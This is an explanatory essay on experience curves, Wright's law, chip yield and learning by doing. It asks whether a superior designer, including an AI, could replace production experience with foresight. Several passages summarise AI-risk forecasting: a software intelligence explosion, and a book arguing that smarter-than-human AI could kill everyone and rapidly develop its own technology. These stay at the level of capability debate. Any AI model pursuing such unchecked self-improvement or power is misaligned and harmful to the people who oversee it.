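# Learning by doing, experience curves, and whether foresight can replace cumulative production

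## What an experience curve is and what is in dispute

An experience curve plots a product's unit cost against cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. The curve slopes downward for airplanes, ships, solar panels and many other goods, and defect rates usually fall along with cost. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, introduced this pattern to engineering in his 1936 article "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". Wright's law, named after him, is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

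The usual explanation for the experience curve is learning by doing, meaning improvement that comes from production itself. This leaves open whether a factory must make many units to learn to make them well, or whether a good enough designer could know beforehand what the factory would otherwise find out. Engineers already do some of their learning before commercial production, using theory, simulation, laboratory work and pilot runs to remove problems. People disagree about how much production experience such work could replace, especially if the designer, human or AI, reasoned much better than present engineers do.

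### What Wright measured and what Arrow added

In 1922, Wright began studying how cost varies with quantity, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967), an Air Force master's thesis that surveys the early literature. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that even after years of collecting data, Wright had fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. The points lay close to a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes. Labour followed an 80% curve, meaning that each doubling of quantity cut it by 20%. Overhead also fell as quantity rose. Raw materials followed a much shallower 95% curve, as *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports.

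Not all of the reasons Wright gave for falling costs involve learning by doing. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes disconcerted them. The time spent setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more airplanes. Better tooling and standard procedures let the company use less skilled labour. Spreading set-up time would lower the average cost even if nobody learned anything. Mishina points out that the list matches, almost item for item, Adam Smith's account in 1776 of why a large pin factory outproduces a small one. Wright labelled the horizontal axis N, meaning the airplane's place in the sequence, and it was mostly later writers who read N as a measure of experience.

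The economist Kenneth Arrow turned that reading into a theory in 1962. Growth models of the time assumed that technology improved as years passed. Arrow objected that such trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and give governments no way to influence progress. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow surveyed psychologists' theories of learning and took from them the view that people learn through experience, specifically by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. Arrow drew his numerical evidence from Wright's airframes, where labour on the Nth airframe was proportional to N^(−1/3), and from the "Horndal effect", which *Learning by Doing* (2011) also cites. At the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, output per hour of labour rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years with no new investment.

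Arrow's definition, which attributes learning to solving new problems, is in some tension with the evidence behind it. Building identical airframes looks like repetition, yet the labor hours per airframe kept falling. Arrow's model measured experience by cumulative investment instead of output, which suits the definition better because new machines bring new problems. If people learn by solving problems, and cumulative output only indicates how many problems a factory has faced, then it matters a good deal whether they could face the same problems more cheaply outside a production line.

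### The formula

In symbols, Wright's law is

C(X) = C1·X^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit, X is cumulative production, C(X) is the cost of unit number X, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever X was to begin with. The learning rate is the percentage saved at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

With a learning rate of 20%, for which b is about 0.32, and a first unit that costs 100, unit 2 costs 80, unit 4 costs 64, unit 100 about 23 and unit 1,000 about 11. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by the same 20% but takes twice as many extra units as the doubling before it, so the first 20% saving takes one extra unit and the same percentage saving after unit 1,000 takes another 1,000 units.

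Older sources need to be read with care because the rule has two versions. According to Colasuonno, Wright's rule described the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far, and J. R. Crawford later restated it for the individual unit, using data from the Second World War. The two versions have nearly the same slope once production is well under way, but different levels. In the example, the thousandth unit costs 11, while the first thousand average about 16.

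A designer's foresight could enter this formula in more than one place. A Boeing study that Colasuonno summarises argued that intense planning and tooling before production lowers the cost of the first unit and also flattens the curve afterwards, because less remains to improve. A steep curve can therefore be a sign of poor preparation. The Stanford Research Institute proposed a variant that captures the idea:

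C(X) = C1·(X + B)^(−b)

B is the experience carried over from similar earlier products, expressed as a number of units, and C1 becomes what the first unit would have cost without that experience. The algebra also allows B to represent knowledge gained by calculation or simulation. With B = 9 in the example, the first unit costs 48 instead of 100, but the thousandth still costs about 11, so a small head start soon makes little difference. With B = 1,000, the first unit would itself cost about 11, and the factory would have to make roughly another thousand units to cut the cost by a further 20%. The dispute is mostly about how large B can get without a production line. B is hard to measure, and according to one report in the thesis, the institute gave up its own formula for that reason.

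The components of total cost also fall at different rates. If labour makes up 60 of the first unit's cost of 100 and materials 40, then at Wright's two rates labour falls to about 6 by unit 1,000 and materials only to 24. The total is about 30, nearly three times what a uniform 20% rate would give. On logarithmic paper, total cost bends towards the slower rate instead of following a straight line, because materials make up a growing share of it. Wright seems to have noticed something similar, since the slope of total cost in the 1936 article changes at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, though the last two points lay far beyond Wright's data.

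### One plant and a whole industry

The B-17 bomber gives an unusually clean example of a single plant's curve, because Boeing built almost all of its B-17s at Plant No. 2 in Seattle. The five airplanes that the plant delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. Mishina fitted the standard formula to the monthly records and got a learning rate of 27.9%. Contrary to the formula, hours per airplane rose again as Boeing cut production back, reaching 21,357 in December 1944, although cumulative production was still growing. The price the government paid fell much less than the hours did, by about 40%, from $242,200 for the first B-17E to $144,824 for the final B-17G, because materials dominated the total cost and the later airplanes carried more equipment.

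An industry's curve adds up every producer in the world and usually tracks price, because firms keep their costs private. Solar modules are the standard case. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* has the price falling from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to more than 578,000. It puts the learning rate at 20%, in line with an average over several published studies. The two endpoints alone, nearly 21 doublings apart, work out at about 24%. (A footnote on the page has 19.3%, because the calculation uses 0.31 where the formula needs an exponent of 0.39.)

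That line reflects changes across an industry, not learning in a single factory. Over those decades manufacturers built larger plants, laboratories raised the efficiency of the panels, silicon became cheaper to refine, and competition squeezed profits. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested forecasts on 51 products and technologies. They list economies of scale, input prices and research spending among the influences that a plot of cost against production leaves out, and they use the term "Wright's law" to stay agnostic about the mechanism. Whether making more units causes the fall at all is a separate question.

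The Boston Consulting Group coined "experience curve" in 1966 to distinguish the two levels. Henderson writes in *The Experience Curve* that the older "learning curve" described labour hours on repetitive tasks, which fell by 10 to 15% per doubling, while the firm's discovery concerned overall cost. The firm's main evidence was semiconductor prices, which in one group of products fell by about 25% with each doubling of the industry's accumulated volume. Many writers now use the two names interchangeably, but the difference still matters for foresight. Anticipating every fault on one production line does not lower the price of silicon, and a better cell design can lower the industry's curve without any learning on a production line.

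### Yield

In some industries, most of the early improvement comes from raising yield, the share of units started that come out usable. Computer chips are the standard example. A chipmaker prints many copies of a chip on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts it up. Processing a wafer costs about the same whether most of its chips work or only a few do.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and independently of one another, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that any one of them ruins the chip it lands on. A chip of area A then collects AD defects on average. For random, independent events of this sort, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that a chip collects none:

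Y = e^(−AD)

For a chip of 1 cm², D = 0.5 gives a yield of 61% and D = 0.1 gives 90%. Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips are free of defects than the formula implies, but the formula is accurate enough to show how much yield depends on D.

If a wafer costs W to process and holds N chips, of which a fraction Y work, each good chip costs W/(N·Y). Raising the yield Y from 61% to 90% therefore cuts the cost of a good chip by about a third, with no change in wages, machines or materials. The same reduction in defect density saves far more on larger chips. For a 4 cm² chip, it raises yield from 14% to 67% and cuts the cost of a good chip by a factor of five.

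The defect density D is a sum over many sources, such as particles shed by one machine, a misaligned layer, or residue from a cleaning step. A yield-limiting defect is one that accounts for a large part of the losses at a given stage. If a single source contributes 0.2 to a total D of 0.5, removing it raises the yield of the 1 cm² chip from 61% to 74%. Much of ramp-up, the period between the first production run and full volume at normal yield, is spent finding such sources one after another. Each usually takes at least one build-test-fix cycle, in which engineers build something, find what is wrong with it, and change the design or the process. In a chip factory, the question about foresight therefore becomes whether anyone could have named the big contributors to D before the first wafers ran.

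Yield also cannot exceed 100%, whereas Wright's formula sets no limit on how far costs can fall. Raising yield from 90% to 100% would cut the cost of each working chip by only a tenth. When chips keep getting cheaper for decades, most of the decline must come from other sources, mainly new designs and new processes, each of which brings new defects.

### How widely learning rates differ

A review from 1984, which Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite, found that the vast majority of published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Those percentages may not look very far apart, but they compound. With a first unit that costs 100:

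| Unit number | 5% learning rate | 20% learning rate | 40% learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 64 | 36 |
| 100 | 71 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 11 | 0.6 |

Rates also differ within a single plant. In a 1952 study described by Colasuonno, W. Z. Hirsch found that machining improved by about 13% per doubling of cumulative output and assembly by about 25%, which fits the general finding that manual work improves faster than machine work. A manufacturer's own history is also an imprecise guide to its future labour needs. When the economist Armen Alchian used curves fitted to particular manufacturers' histories to predict labour for the first thousand aircraft, the predictions were off by 22% on average, only slightly better than the 25% error from an industry-wide curve.

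Some products show no learning. Way and colleagues report that minerals and fossil fuels have exponents near zero over the long run, and that many technologies never show falling costs. According to Our World in Data, most technologies do not follow Wright's law. The price of a bicycle, a fridge or a coal power plant may fall somewhat as production grows, but not by a steady percentage with each doubling. A few estimates are negative. Goff, a blogger who writes about energy subsidies, cites a review in which the ranges for nuclear power, onshore wind and gas plants extend below zero, meaning that cost rose as production grew. Goff doubts that building more of something could itself make it more expensive, and concludes that other causes must have outweighed any learning. That seems right, but if other causes can push a measured rate below zero, they can also push one up to 30%.

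All this is hard to reconcile with Henderson's claim that the effect is so universal that "its absence is almost a warning of mismanagement". Henderson's firm based advice to clients on the curve, and researchers have more reason to publish a curve that slopes down than a flat one. Costs often fall as cumulative production of manufactured goods rises, especially when the goods are new, but this is not a general law of production.

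### Three positions

Suppose a superior designer, who reasons much better than present engineers but starts from the same records and instruments, wants to make something new. One view is that production is indispensable, because the faults that matter arise from details of materials, machines and people that nobody can know until a factory runs. A second view is that foresight can replace most production experience, because most of those faults follow from physics and practice that engineers already have on record, and a superior designer would remove them before the first run. A third view is that a superior designer would still have to move along the curve by making units, but would learn more from each one. This would raise the designer's effective experience, which is cumulative production multiplied by learning per unit.

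## The case that only production can teach production

People who think production is indispensable argue that a designer cannot know enough beforehand. The parts of a process can affect one another in more ways than anyone could check, and which of those effects matter depends on design choices that engineers are still making. Many of the relevant facts about materials, machines and sites are unrecorded. Some faults are too rare to appear until the factory has made very many units. If all of this is true, even a superior designer would lack information that better reasoning could not supply.

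Much of the argument goes back to the economist Nathan Rosenberg. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), he wrote that a new technology may arrive with innumerable "bugs", some of which become apparent only after extensive use. One chapter, *Learning by using*, treats innovation as several distinct kinds of learning, at least one of which Rosenberg thought economists had overlooked. Learning by using is what people find out by operating a finished product rather than by making it. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) cites Rosenberg's example of a jet engine, whose maintenance after ten years in service may cost only 30% of what it cost at first.

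### More interactions than anyone can check

A process with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interact. Ten parts have 45 pairs, while 1,000 parts have 499,500, or 11,100 times as many. Some faults occur only when three parts interact, and 1,000 parts have about 166 million groups of three.

Even these figures are too low, because parts interact through their particular properties. The properties that von Hippel and Tyre list for a circuit board include its colour, shape, weight, chemical composition, resonant frequency and flexibility. If each of 1,000 parts had ten properties that could matter, there would be nearly 50 million pairs of properties. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 400 years.

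Von Hippel and Tyre credit Rosenberg, and a 1990 article by K. F. Habermeier, with the claim that interactions between a product and the place where people use it are sometimes too complex to predict. Based on their own study of 27 problems with two new factory machines, they argue that use exposes the faults anyway, because running a machine brings all of its properties up against all of the factory's, and something visibly goes wrong where the two do not fit. They call this "interference finding" and compare it to a way of flattening a metal surface. The engineer inks a perfectly flat steel block, rubs the metal against it, and grinds down the spots that pick up ink, without having to predict where the high spots are.

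The raw number of pairs exaggerates the difficulty, because most properties have no effect on one another and an experienced engineer can quickly dismiss whole groups of them. But the faults that surprise people are often ones that somebody dismissed this way or never thought of.

Engineers often switch between alternatives during development, which makes the search harder because each switch changes which facts they need. The colour of a circuit board doesn't matter to a machine that places components on it until the machine's designers decide to guide it with a camera. Even then, yellow boards are a problem only if the chosen camera and lighting cannot pick out metal against yellow, as happened with one of the two machines. The factory's staff knew that board colours varied, but they had no reason to think the designers would care.

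### Facts that are in no record

Gaps in the existing records limit even a superior designer. Some of the missing facts are in people's heads. Von Hippel (1995), in *User Learning, "Sticky Information," and User-Based Design*, calls information "sticky" when moving it from users to manufacturers is very costly or impossible. Where engineers work on a problem also affects what they notice. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, followed engineers dealing with problems in new manufacturing equipment and found that different settings held different clues about the same underlying issues. A designer who reads a report from the factory gets only the clues its writer noticed.

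Other facts are missing because nobody has measured them, such as how much a supplier's material varies from batch to batch. Some do not exist yet when the designer is at work, because the factory's workers and engineers keep changing it to solve problems of their own, even after the new machine arrives. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast this with the first supersonic airplane, whose engineers did not know all the stresses it would meet but could count on the physics staying the same while they found out. Von Hippel and Tyre think it very unlikely that designers could get this sort of information about a factory in any other way.

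This is probably the best reason to doubt that foresight could replace everything people learn in a factory, but it depends on who runs the factory. The uncertainty arises because people make changes independently and the designer hears about them later. A designer who also controlled the production line, or whom everyone had to consult before altering it, would face much less uncertainty.

Rosenberg's most striking case is telephone switching. When Bell Laboratories developed electronic switching systems, its staff underestimated how hard it would be to program them to respond correctly in every situation. According to a company history that Rosenberg quotes, they smoothed out the program only by letting the system handle real traffic, a process that "could never have taken place in the development laboratory". The case is good evidence that capable engineers with ample resources failed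 to foresee the faults, but weaker evidence that this work could never be done in a laboratory. Bell's staff were limited to the tools of their time, and nothing in the quotation indicates that they tried alternatives such as recording real traffic and running it through a test system.

### Rare faults and slow faults

A fault that affects one unit in 10,000 will probably not appear in a pilot run of 100, however closely engineers inspect the units. If they do not already suspect the cause, they may not find the fault until volume production.

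A single fault of this kind hardly affects cost, however, because it lowers yield by only a hundredth of a percentage point. It therefore cannot be the defect that holds up a ramp-up. A thousand different faults, each striking one unit in 10,000, would spoil nearly a tenth of all units, and a mature factory may well have such losses. Unless they are this numerous, rare faults matter mainly where failure is dangerous or repair is difficult. Rosenberg mentions undersea cables and communications satellites, which technicians cannot easily reach.

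Reliability is also hard to plan for. The economist Burton Klein, whom Rosenberg quotes, thought that radar developers had probably spent more on reliability problems than on all others combined. He considered these problems, and the time needed to overcome them, among the most unpredictable things about new equipment.

Some faults appear only after long use, no matter how many units the manufacturer has built. Rosenberg's example is metal fatigue in airplanes. William Hughes made the same point about power stations in 1971, in a passage that Rosenberg also quotes. As utilities moved to larger generating units, the most uncertain problems might not show up until a unit had run for a few years. Hughes concluded that the necessary experience "cannot be acquired by increasing the number of similar new units". He thought the whole industry should build only a few pioneering units, usually between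 two and half a dozen, during the first two or three years of a major advance.

This is a problem for the view that engineers learn from production volume. Hughes agreed that engineers could not foresee the faults, but expected them to learn by operating a handful of units for several years. Building fifty at once would have repeated the same undiscovered fault fifty times. Much of Rosenberg's other evidence has the same limitation, since people learned about jet engines and telephone switches from using them rather than from cumulative production.

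### Impossible, or only expensive?

Von Hippel and Tyre consider prediction in a stable environment possible but "complex and costly", and they list ways to do more of it. A laboratory can simulate the factory more completely, much as airlines train pilots in simulators so accurate that the hours count as flying time. Engineers can use fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Firms can hire people who have seen similar products fail, reuse components that have already worked well in the field, or build in safety margins and backups so that an unforeseen variation does less harm. Designers of nuclear power plants do a great deal of this because failure would cost so much, but for most products it is cheaper to wait for faults to appear in the factory.

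If that is right, how much foresight factories use today depends partly on the cost of engineers' time. It would be absurd for a firm to pay engineers for the 400 years of checking in the earlier example, but the same work might be a modest job for many copies of an AI system running in parallel. Such a system could also repeat the whole check whenever the design changed. Cheaper analysis would therefore weaken both the argument from the number of interactions and the argument from unsettled designs.

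Better reasoning would help less with missing facts. It can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, unless the value can be derived from what is already on record. The designer would have to take the measurement, ask someone who knows, or accept the extra expense of a design that works across the whole plausible range. All of these are possible before volume production, though they may require samples of the real material, time on the real machines, or a pilot run.

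A stronger claim is that some faults are unpredictable in principle. In a conference talk, Holt (2024), a technical fellow at Boeing, distinguished "weak emergence", which engineers rely on when they design an airplane to do what none of its parts can do alone, from "strong emergence", which analysis cannot predict. If most factory faults were of the strong kind, only production could reveal them. The case of the yellow circuit boards suggests that they are not, because once engineers had diagnosed the fault, they could explain it from ordinary facts about a camera, a light and a board. They might still have been unable to pick it out beforehand from millions of candidates, but the obstacle would have been search and information.

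The argument gives good reason to think that designers need contact with real materials, machines and sites, but much less reason to think that they need thousands of units.

### Deployment as the teacher of AI

Some writers now make a similar argument about AI's abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a data centre full of them will soon produce a system that surpasses people at nearly everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving on its own tests without becoming much more capable outside the laboratory.

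The argument assumes that people need practice to get good at most things. AI companies lack the data their systems would need for practice, because for most jobs people have left descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Reed compares learning from such material to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, since the text programmers leave behind is the work. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples. Likewise, a factory's effective experience stays at zero until it produces something.

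Reed gives two reasons why simulation would not fill the gap. One is that an AI without access to the real task cannot tell whether it is improving. Reed cites a programming benchmark on which the software's maintainers would not have accepted almost half of the solutions that automatic graders passed. The same problem applies to factories, because a simulated factory with only green circuit boards would pass a machine that fails on yellow ones.

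The other reason, which Reed considers more fundamental and more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that information about what people want does not exist until they make choices in a market. Even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not supply it. That may limit how well a designer can decide what to make, but it has little bearing on how to make it, since whether a solder joint holds does not depend on anyone's preferences.

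Reed's closest example to manufacturing is a drone. Reed accepts that current AI could help people design better drones faster, but doubts that a future model could design a superior one from start to finish without advice from the front line or the chance to see its first prototypes crash. The need for advice could last as long as the war, because soldiers' needs change as the enemy adapts, much as a factory changes around a new machine. Watching a few prototypes crash, however, takes only a few build-test-fix cycles, far less than large cumulative production. Reed presents the essay as deliberately provocative and describes the claim about missing data as "partly a guess".

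Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a related view through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treated AI as the same general kind of technology as electricity or the internet. In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on how large AI's effects could be. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does.

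That is mostly a claim about institutions. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) takes an example from their statement, in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials. Such a limit can hold even if the designer has foreseen every fault, because regulators and customers may still want the evidence.

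In a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". Adoption therefore limits the speed of innovation, because each feeds the other. The slides give the example of self-driving, which took decades. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

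### Forethought's reply

The research organisation Forethought addressed arguments of this kind in a 2026 article about data bottlenecks. Most of the article is about AI research, and whether a shortage of data would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre. Forethought concludes that the shortage would slow the early stages but not prevent acceleration. One reason is that the systems must perform in AI research itself, a setting to which AI companies have complete access. The companies can watch a system fail, work out why, and train it again. The designer of a new factory has no such access until somebody builds it.

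In the last part of the article, on other kinds of work, Forethought grants that a trained AI system often generalises badly, so that one trained on chess cannot play Go. But the learning method can transfer even when the trained system does not. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, used the same method to master both games, and a network design that researchers developed for text also works for images, audio and robot control. Forethought therefore expects AI researchers in a data centre to find a method that learns from as little data as a person needs. Reed objects that they could not judge such a method without real problems. Forethought replies that they could test it across very different digital tasks and a few physical ones.

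The examples support only part of this. AlphaZero could play itself as often as its developers liked, and images were plentiful. These cases show one method working in several fields where practice was abundant, but not how well it would work where practice is scarce and each attempt uses up material and machine time.

Forethought also proposes a way to collect the missing data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would capture about 300 years of experience in that job. Companies might refuse to share what gives them an advantage over competitors, but an AI company could pay them well or train a system for their use alone. Forethought guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

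The article mentions factories only briefly, giving the operation of factory machines as an example of knowledge that training data may lack. The recording scheme could probably capture much of what skilled operators do, including habits that no manual describes. It would capture less of what they cannot see, such as a defect inside a chip, and the 300 years of experience would come from production lines already running. So Forethought's forecast is mainly about how quickly AI could take over existing work. A new process would have no operators to record, and its designers would have to get the missing facts from related processes, laboratory measurements or their own first runs.

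## The case that foresight can replace most production experience

People who hold this view believe that reasoning can replace most tests, though they seldom claim it could replace all of them. They believe engineers now run so many tests because reasoning is slow and expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to AI in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. Part of the supplement discusses how quickly such an AI could develop its own technology.

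*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* begins by conceding that minds that thought a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. It gives the analogy of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Likewise, if a build-test-fix cycle takes ten weeks of machine time and two weeks of thinking by engineers, instant thought would save only two of the twelve weeks. Saving more would require fewer cycles or shorter ones.

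### Ways to save a test

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways to get them, all of which have equivalents in a factory. Sometimes a designer can skip a test because earlier observations contain the answer. The designers of the machine that failed on yellow circuit boards could have looked up which colours of board suppliers sold, and worked out that the camera would not distinguish yellow from metal. In other cases a quicker test is just as reliable. Measuring a film on a wafer right after it is deposited can expose a fault weeks before an electrical test of the finished chip would.

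A designer can also run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If each test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of 25 will be right about 98% of the time. This works only if their errors are independent. If 25 small samples all differ from the real part in the same way, they may all give the same wrong answer.

Another option is to test several things in one run and separate their effects afterwards. Trying every combination of seven settings, each either high or low, takes 128 runs. A standard statistical design can estimate the effect of each setting from eight runs, but a joint effect of two settings can then look like the effect of a third. Sixteen runs are enough to prevent that particular confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares think complicated data is acceptable when thinking takes fewer resources than testing.

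Better apparatus can speed up the experiments themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that, instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. Chipmakers do something similar when they put hundreds of small test circuits on one wafer.

The remaining method is to take the ten best guesses about how the world works and build something that works under all of them. A machine with adjustable lighting, for instance, could cope with boards of any colour. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they describe as carrying two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. The design actually used a switch, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Article spotlight* (2026), which summarises new work by the historian David Kaiser. The physicist Carroll Alley had calculated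 that clocks in orbit would run fast by 445 parts in a trillion, or about 38 microseconds a day. Some people doubted this, so the satellite NTS-2 went up in 1977 with a switch that could turn the relativity correction on or off. The clock in orbit closely matched the prediction.

The switch let engineers launch before they had settled the argument, but they still settled it by measurement. They also knew exactly which question was open. Hedging takes a lot of resources when many questions are open, and it offers little protection against a fault nobody has thought of.

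Two of the six methods, reading the answer from old data and designing for every possibility, can remove the need for a test. The other four make tests quicker or more informative, which is close to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's argument that better minds would have a steeper experience curve. None of the six needs volume production. If laboratory samples and pilot runs can supply the missing facts, the list supports the claim that foresight could replace most of what factories now learn by making thousands of units.

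### What experience is for

Thane Ruthenis makes a more abstract argument in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis argues that practical skill consists of rules of thumb about which actions are likely to work in a given environment for a given goal. Deriving such a rule requires knowing the goal and how the environment is structured. In this view, past attempts are useful because they reveal that structure, so someone who already knew it would learn nothing from further attempts.

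Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A newcomer who has just heard the rules can see at a glance that the centre is a good opening move, without having played a game. (Four of the eight winning lines pass through it, more than through any other square.)

In tic-tac-toe, though, the rules fully define the game, and players know them from the start. Ruthenis acknowledges that in most of life people usually have to infer the rules from how things turn out, and that experience is often the most efficient way to do it. A factory's engineers are in the same position. They may know the relevant physics well and still not know that one machine sheds particles when it warms up.

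A commenter on the essay objected that Ruthenis had assumed the one thing that people need experience to find out. The commenter argued that outside fields like mathematics, designers need some contact with reality because they can measure the world only to limited precision. The commenter also pointed out that the essay did not contain "a single example of a major engineering/technology breakthrough" made without practical experience.

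Ruthenis replied that it should be possible to build a rocket that works first time without any prototypes, because engineers could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, including many unrelated to rockets. Ruthenis's explanation for why they don't work this way is that it would usually cost far too much. Ruthenis argues only that the approach is possible, and still gives no example of it. Ruthenis also accepts that the designer must experiment, and denies only that the experiments must involve the product. That is plausible for physical laws, but harder to believe for the quirks of a particular production line. Small welding experiments can show how a joint forms, but not how a particular welding machine drifts during a shift.

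On precision, Ruthenis answered that a technology needing more precision than anyone can attain is impossible by any method, including trial and error. That seems wrong, because people can often reach a result they could not have calculated. A piano tuner turns the pin until the note is right, without working out the string's tension beforehand. Factories similarly adjust temperatures and pressures by watching the product.

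Another commenter compared the problem to a worn pinball table. Even an unlimited intelligence could not play it expertly from a photograph, because the photograph would not show every dent and weak bumper. But the AI would not need the thousands of games that a person does. It could film the ball rolling across the whole surface a few times from different directions. The commenter concluded that intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments, but never to zero. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, another essay on the forum, similarly argues that a far more intelligent AI could learn from much less data but would still need some.

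Ruthenis responded that the laws of physics are simpler than a pinball table and that every observation gives some information about them. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, got more out of existing data than biologists had. Ruthenis added that the filmed ball fits the original argument, since it reveals the table's structure without anyone practising the game.

The two now mostly agree about the table and disagree about whether designing a new technology is more like learning physics or learning one table. Starting up a factory involves both, but the facts missing from the record are mostly particulars, like those of one table. AlphaFold also had unusually good data to learn from because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, whereas a new production process has no such archive.

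Another objection is that nobody can simulate a rocket engine from the basic laws of physics in a reasonable time. Engineers use simplified models instead, and they need experiments to find out which simplifications are safe. Faster computers and better methods would weaken this objection, but how much depends on how well simulations predict real processes.

### Einstein's theory

Yudkowsky and Soares also support their case with historical examples. An example is relevant to production only if somebody made something cheaply, in quantity and with few defects, without first learning how on the production line. Confirming a theory or building a single working object doesn't meet that condition.

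General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of how much a good reasoner can get from old data. They write that the theory went eight years without a test on new observations, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. The delay blocked no real progress, they argue, because careful thinkers could already tell that the theory was right from its explanation of Mercury's orbit. Many scientists gave this evidence less weight because the observations were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that attitude as a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating.

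By the 1860s, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century. In 1913, Einstein and Michele Besso found that a draft of general relativity accounted for only 18 of the 43, as Janssen and Renn (2021) recount in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*. The finished theory of November 1915 accounted for all of them. Old data could separate a wrong theory from a right one, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. But Einstein did not abandon the draft over the 1913 result, and he never mentioned that result until after he had redone the calculation with the correct theory, as *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) points out. A better reasoner might have recognized from the result, two years earlier, that the draft was wrong.

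The figure of eight years is misleading because it counts from 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the bending that the finished theory gives. He doubled the prediction in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse (Will, 2014, *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*). The Mercury evidence also didn't convince everyone, and some astronomers kept looking for Vulcan, a hypothetical planet near the Sun whose pull would have explained the same discrepancy.

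The lesson applies partly to factories. Old yield records can test an engineer's new explanation for a defect as fairly as new production can. However, general relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to match Mercury's orbit, so an exact match was very unlikely to be luck. Explanations of yield losses usually have many adjustable numbers and can fit old records too easily. General relativity also describes laws that hold everywhere, while a factory has faults of its own.

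### Space probes

Software is cheap to change, so programmers release products that don't quite work and fix them later. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with space probes, which are so expensive to lose that engineers work hard to get them right before launch. The contrast is fair and matches what von Hippel and Tyre observed about nuclear power plants.

Even so, engineers learned to build reliable probes partly from failed missions. Ranger 7, which photographed the Moon in 1964, was the first success after 13 consecutive failures (NASA, *Ranger 7*). Long experience since then has not made foresight easy. Young (2018), testifying to the US Congress about an independent review of the James Webb Space Telescope, said the launch had slipped by 29 months at a cost of about $1 billion. Young blamed human errors, embedded problems, a lack of experience in areas such as the sunshield, excessive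 optimism and the system's complexity.

The telescope worked when it finally reached space, so its builders had caught the serious faults on the ground. They did this partly by building and testing the real object over many years, and NASA estimated the total cost at $9.66 billion. A telescope that works is a success at almost any price, but a factory that spent that much on each unit would fail. Probes are therefore good evidence that the first unit can work, but they provide no evidence that its cost, C1 in Wright's formula, can be low.

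### Sequencing the genome

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA, did involve running a process cheaply and in bulk. Planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished about two years early and $300 million under budget, counting only US spending. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this to people who kept noticing bottlenecks and working on them.

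The price of sequencing fell more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2002. It was as high as $10 per base in 1990, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). By November 2002 it was less than 9 cents per finished base, according to the Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area*, which lists the goal as less than 25 cents.

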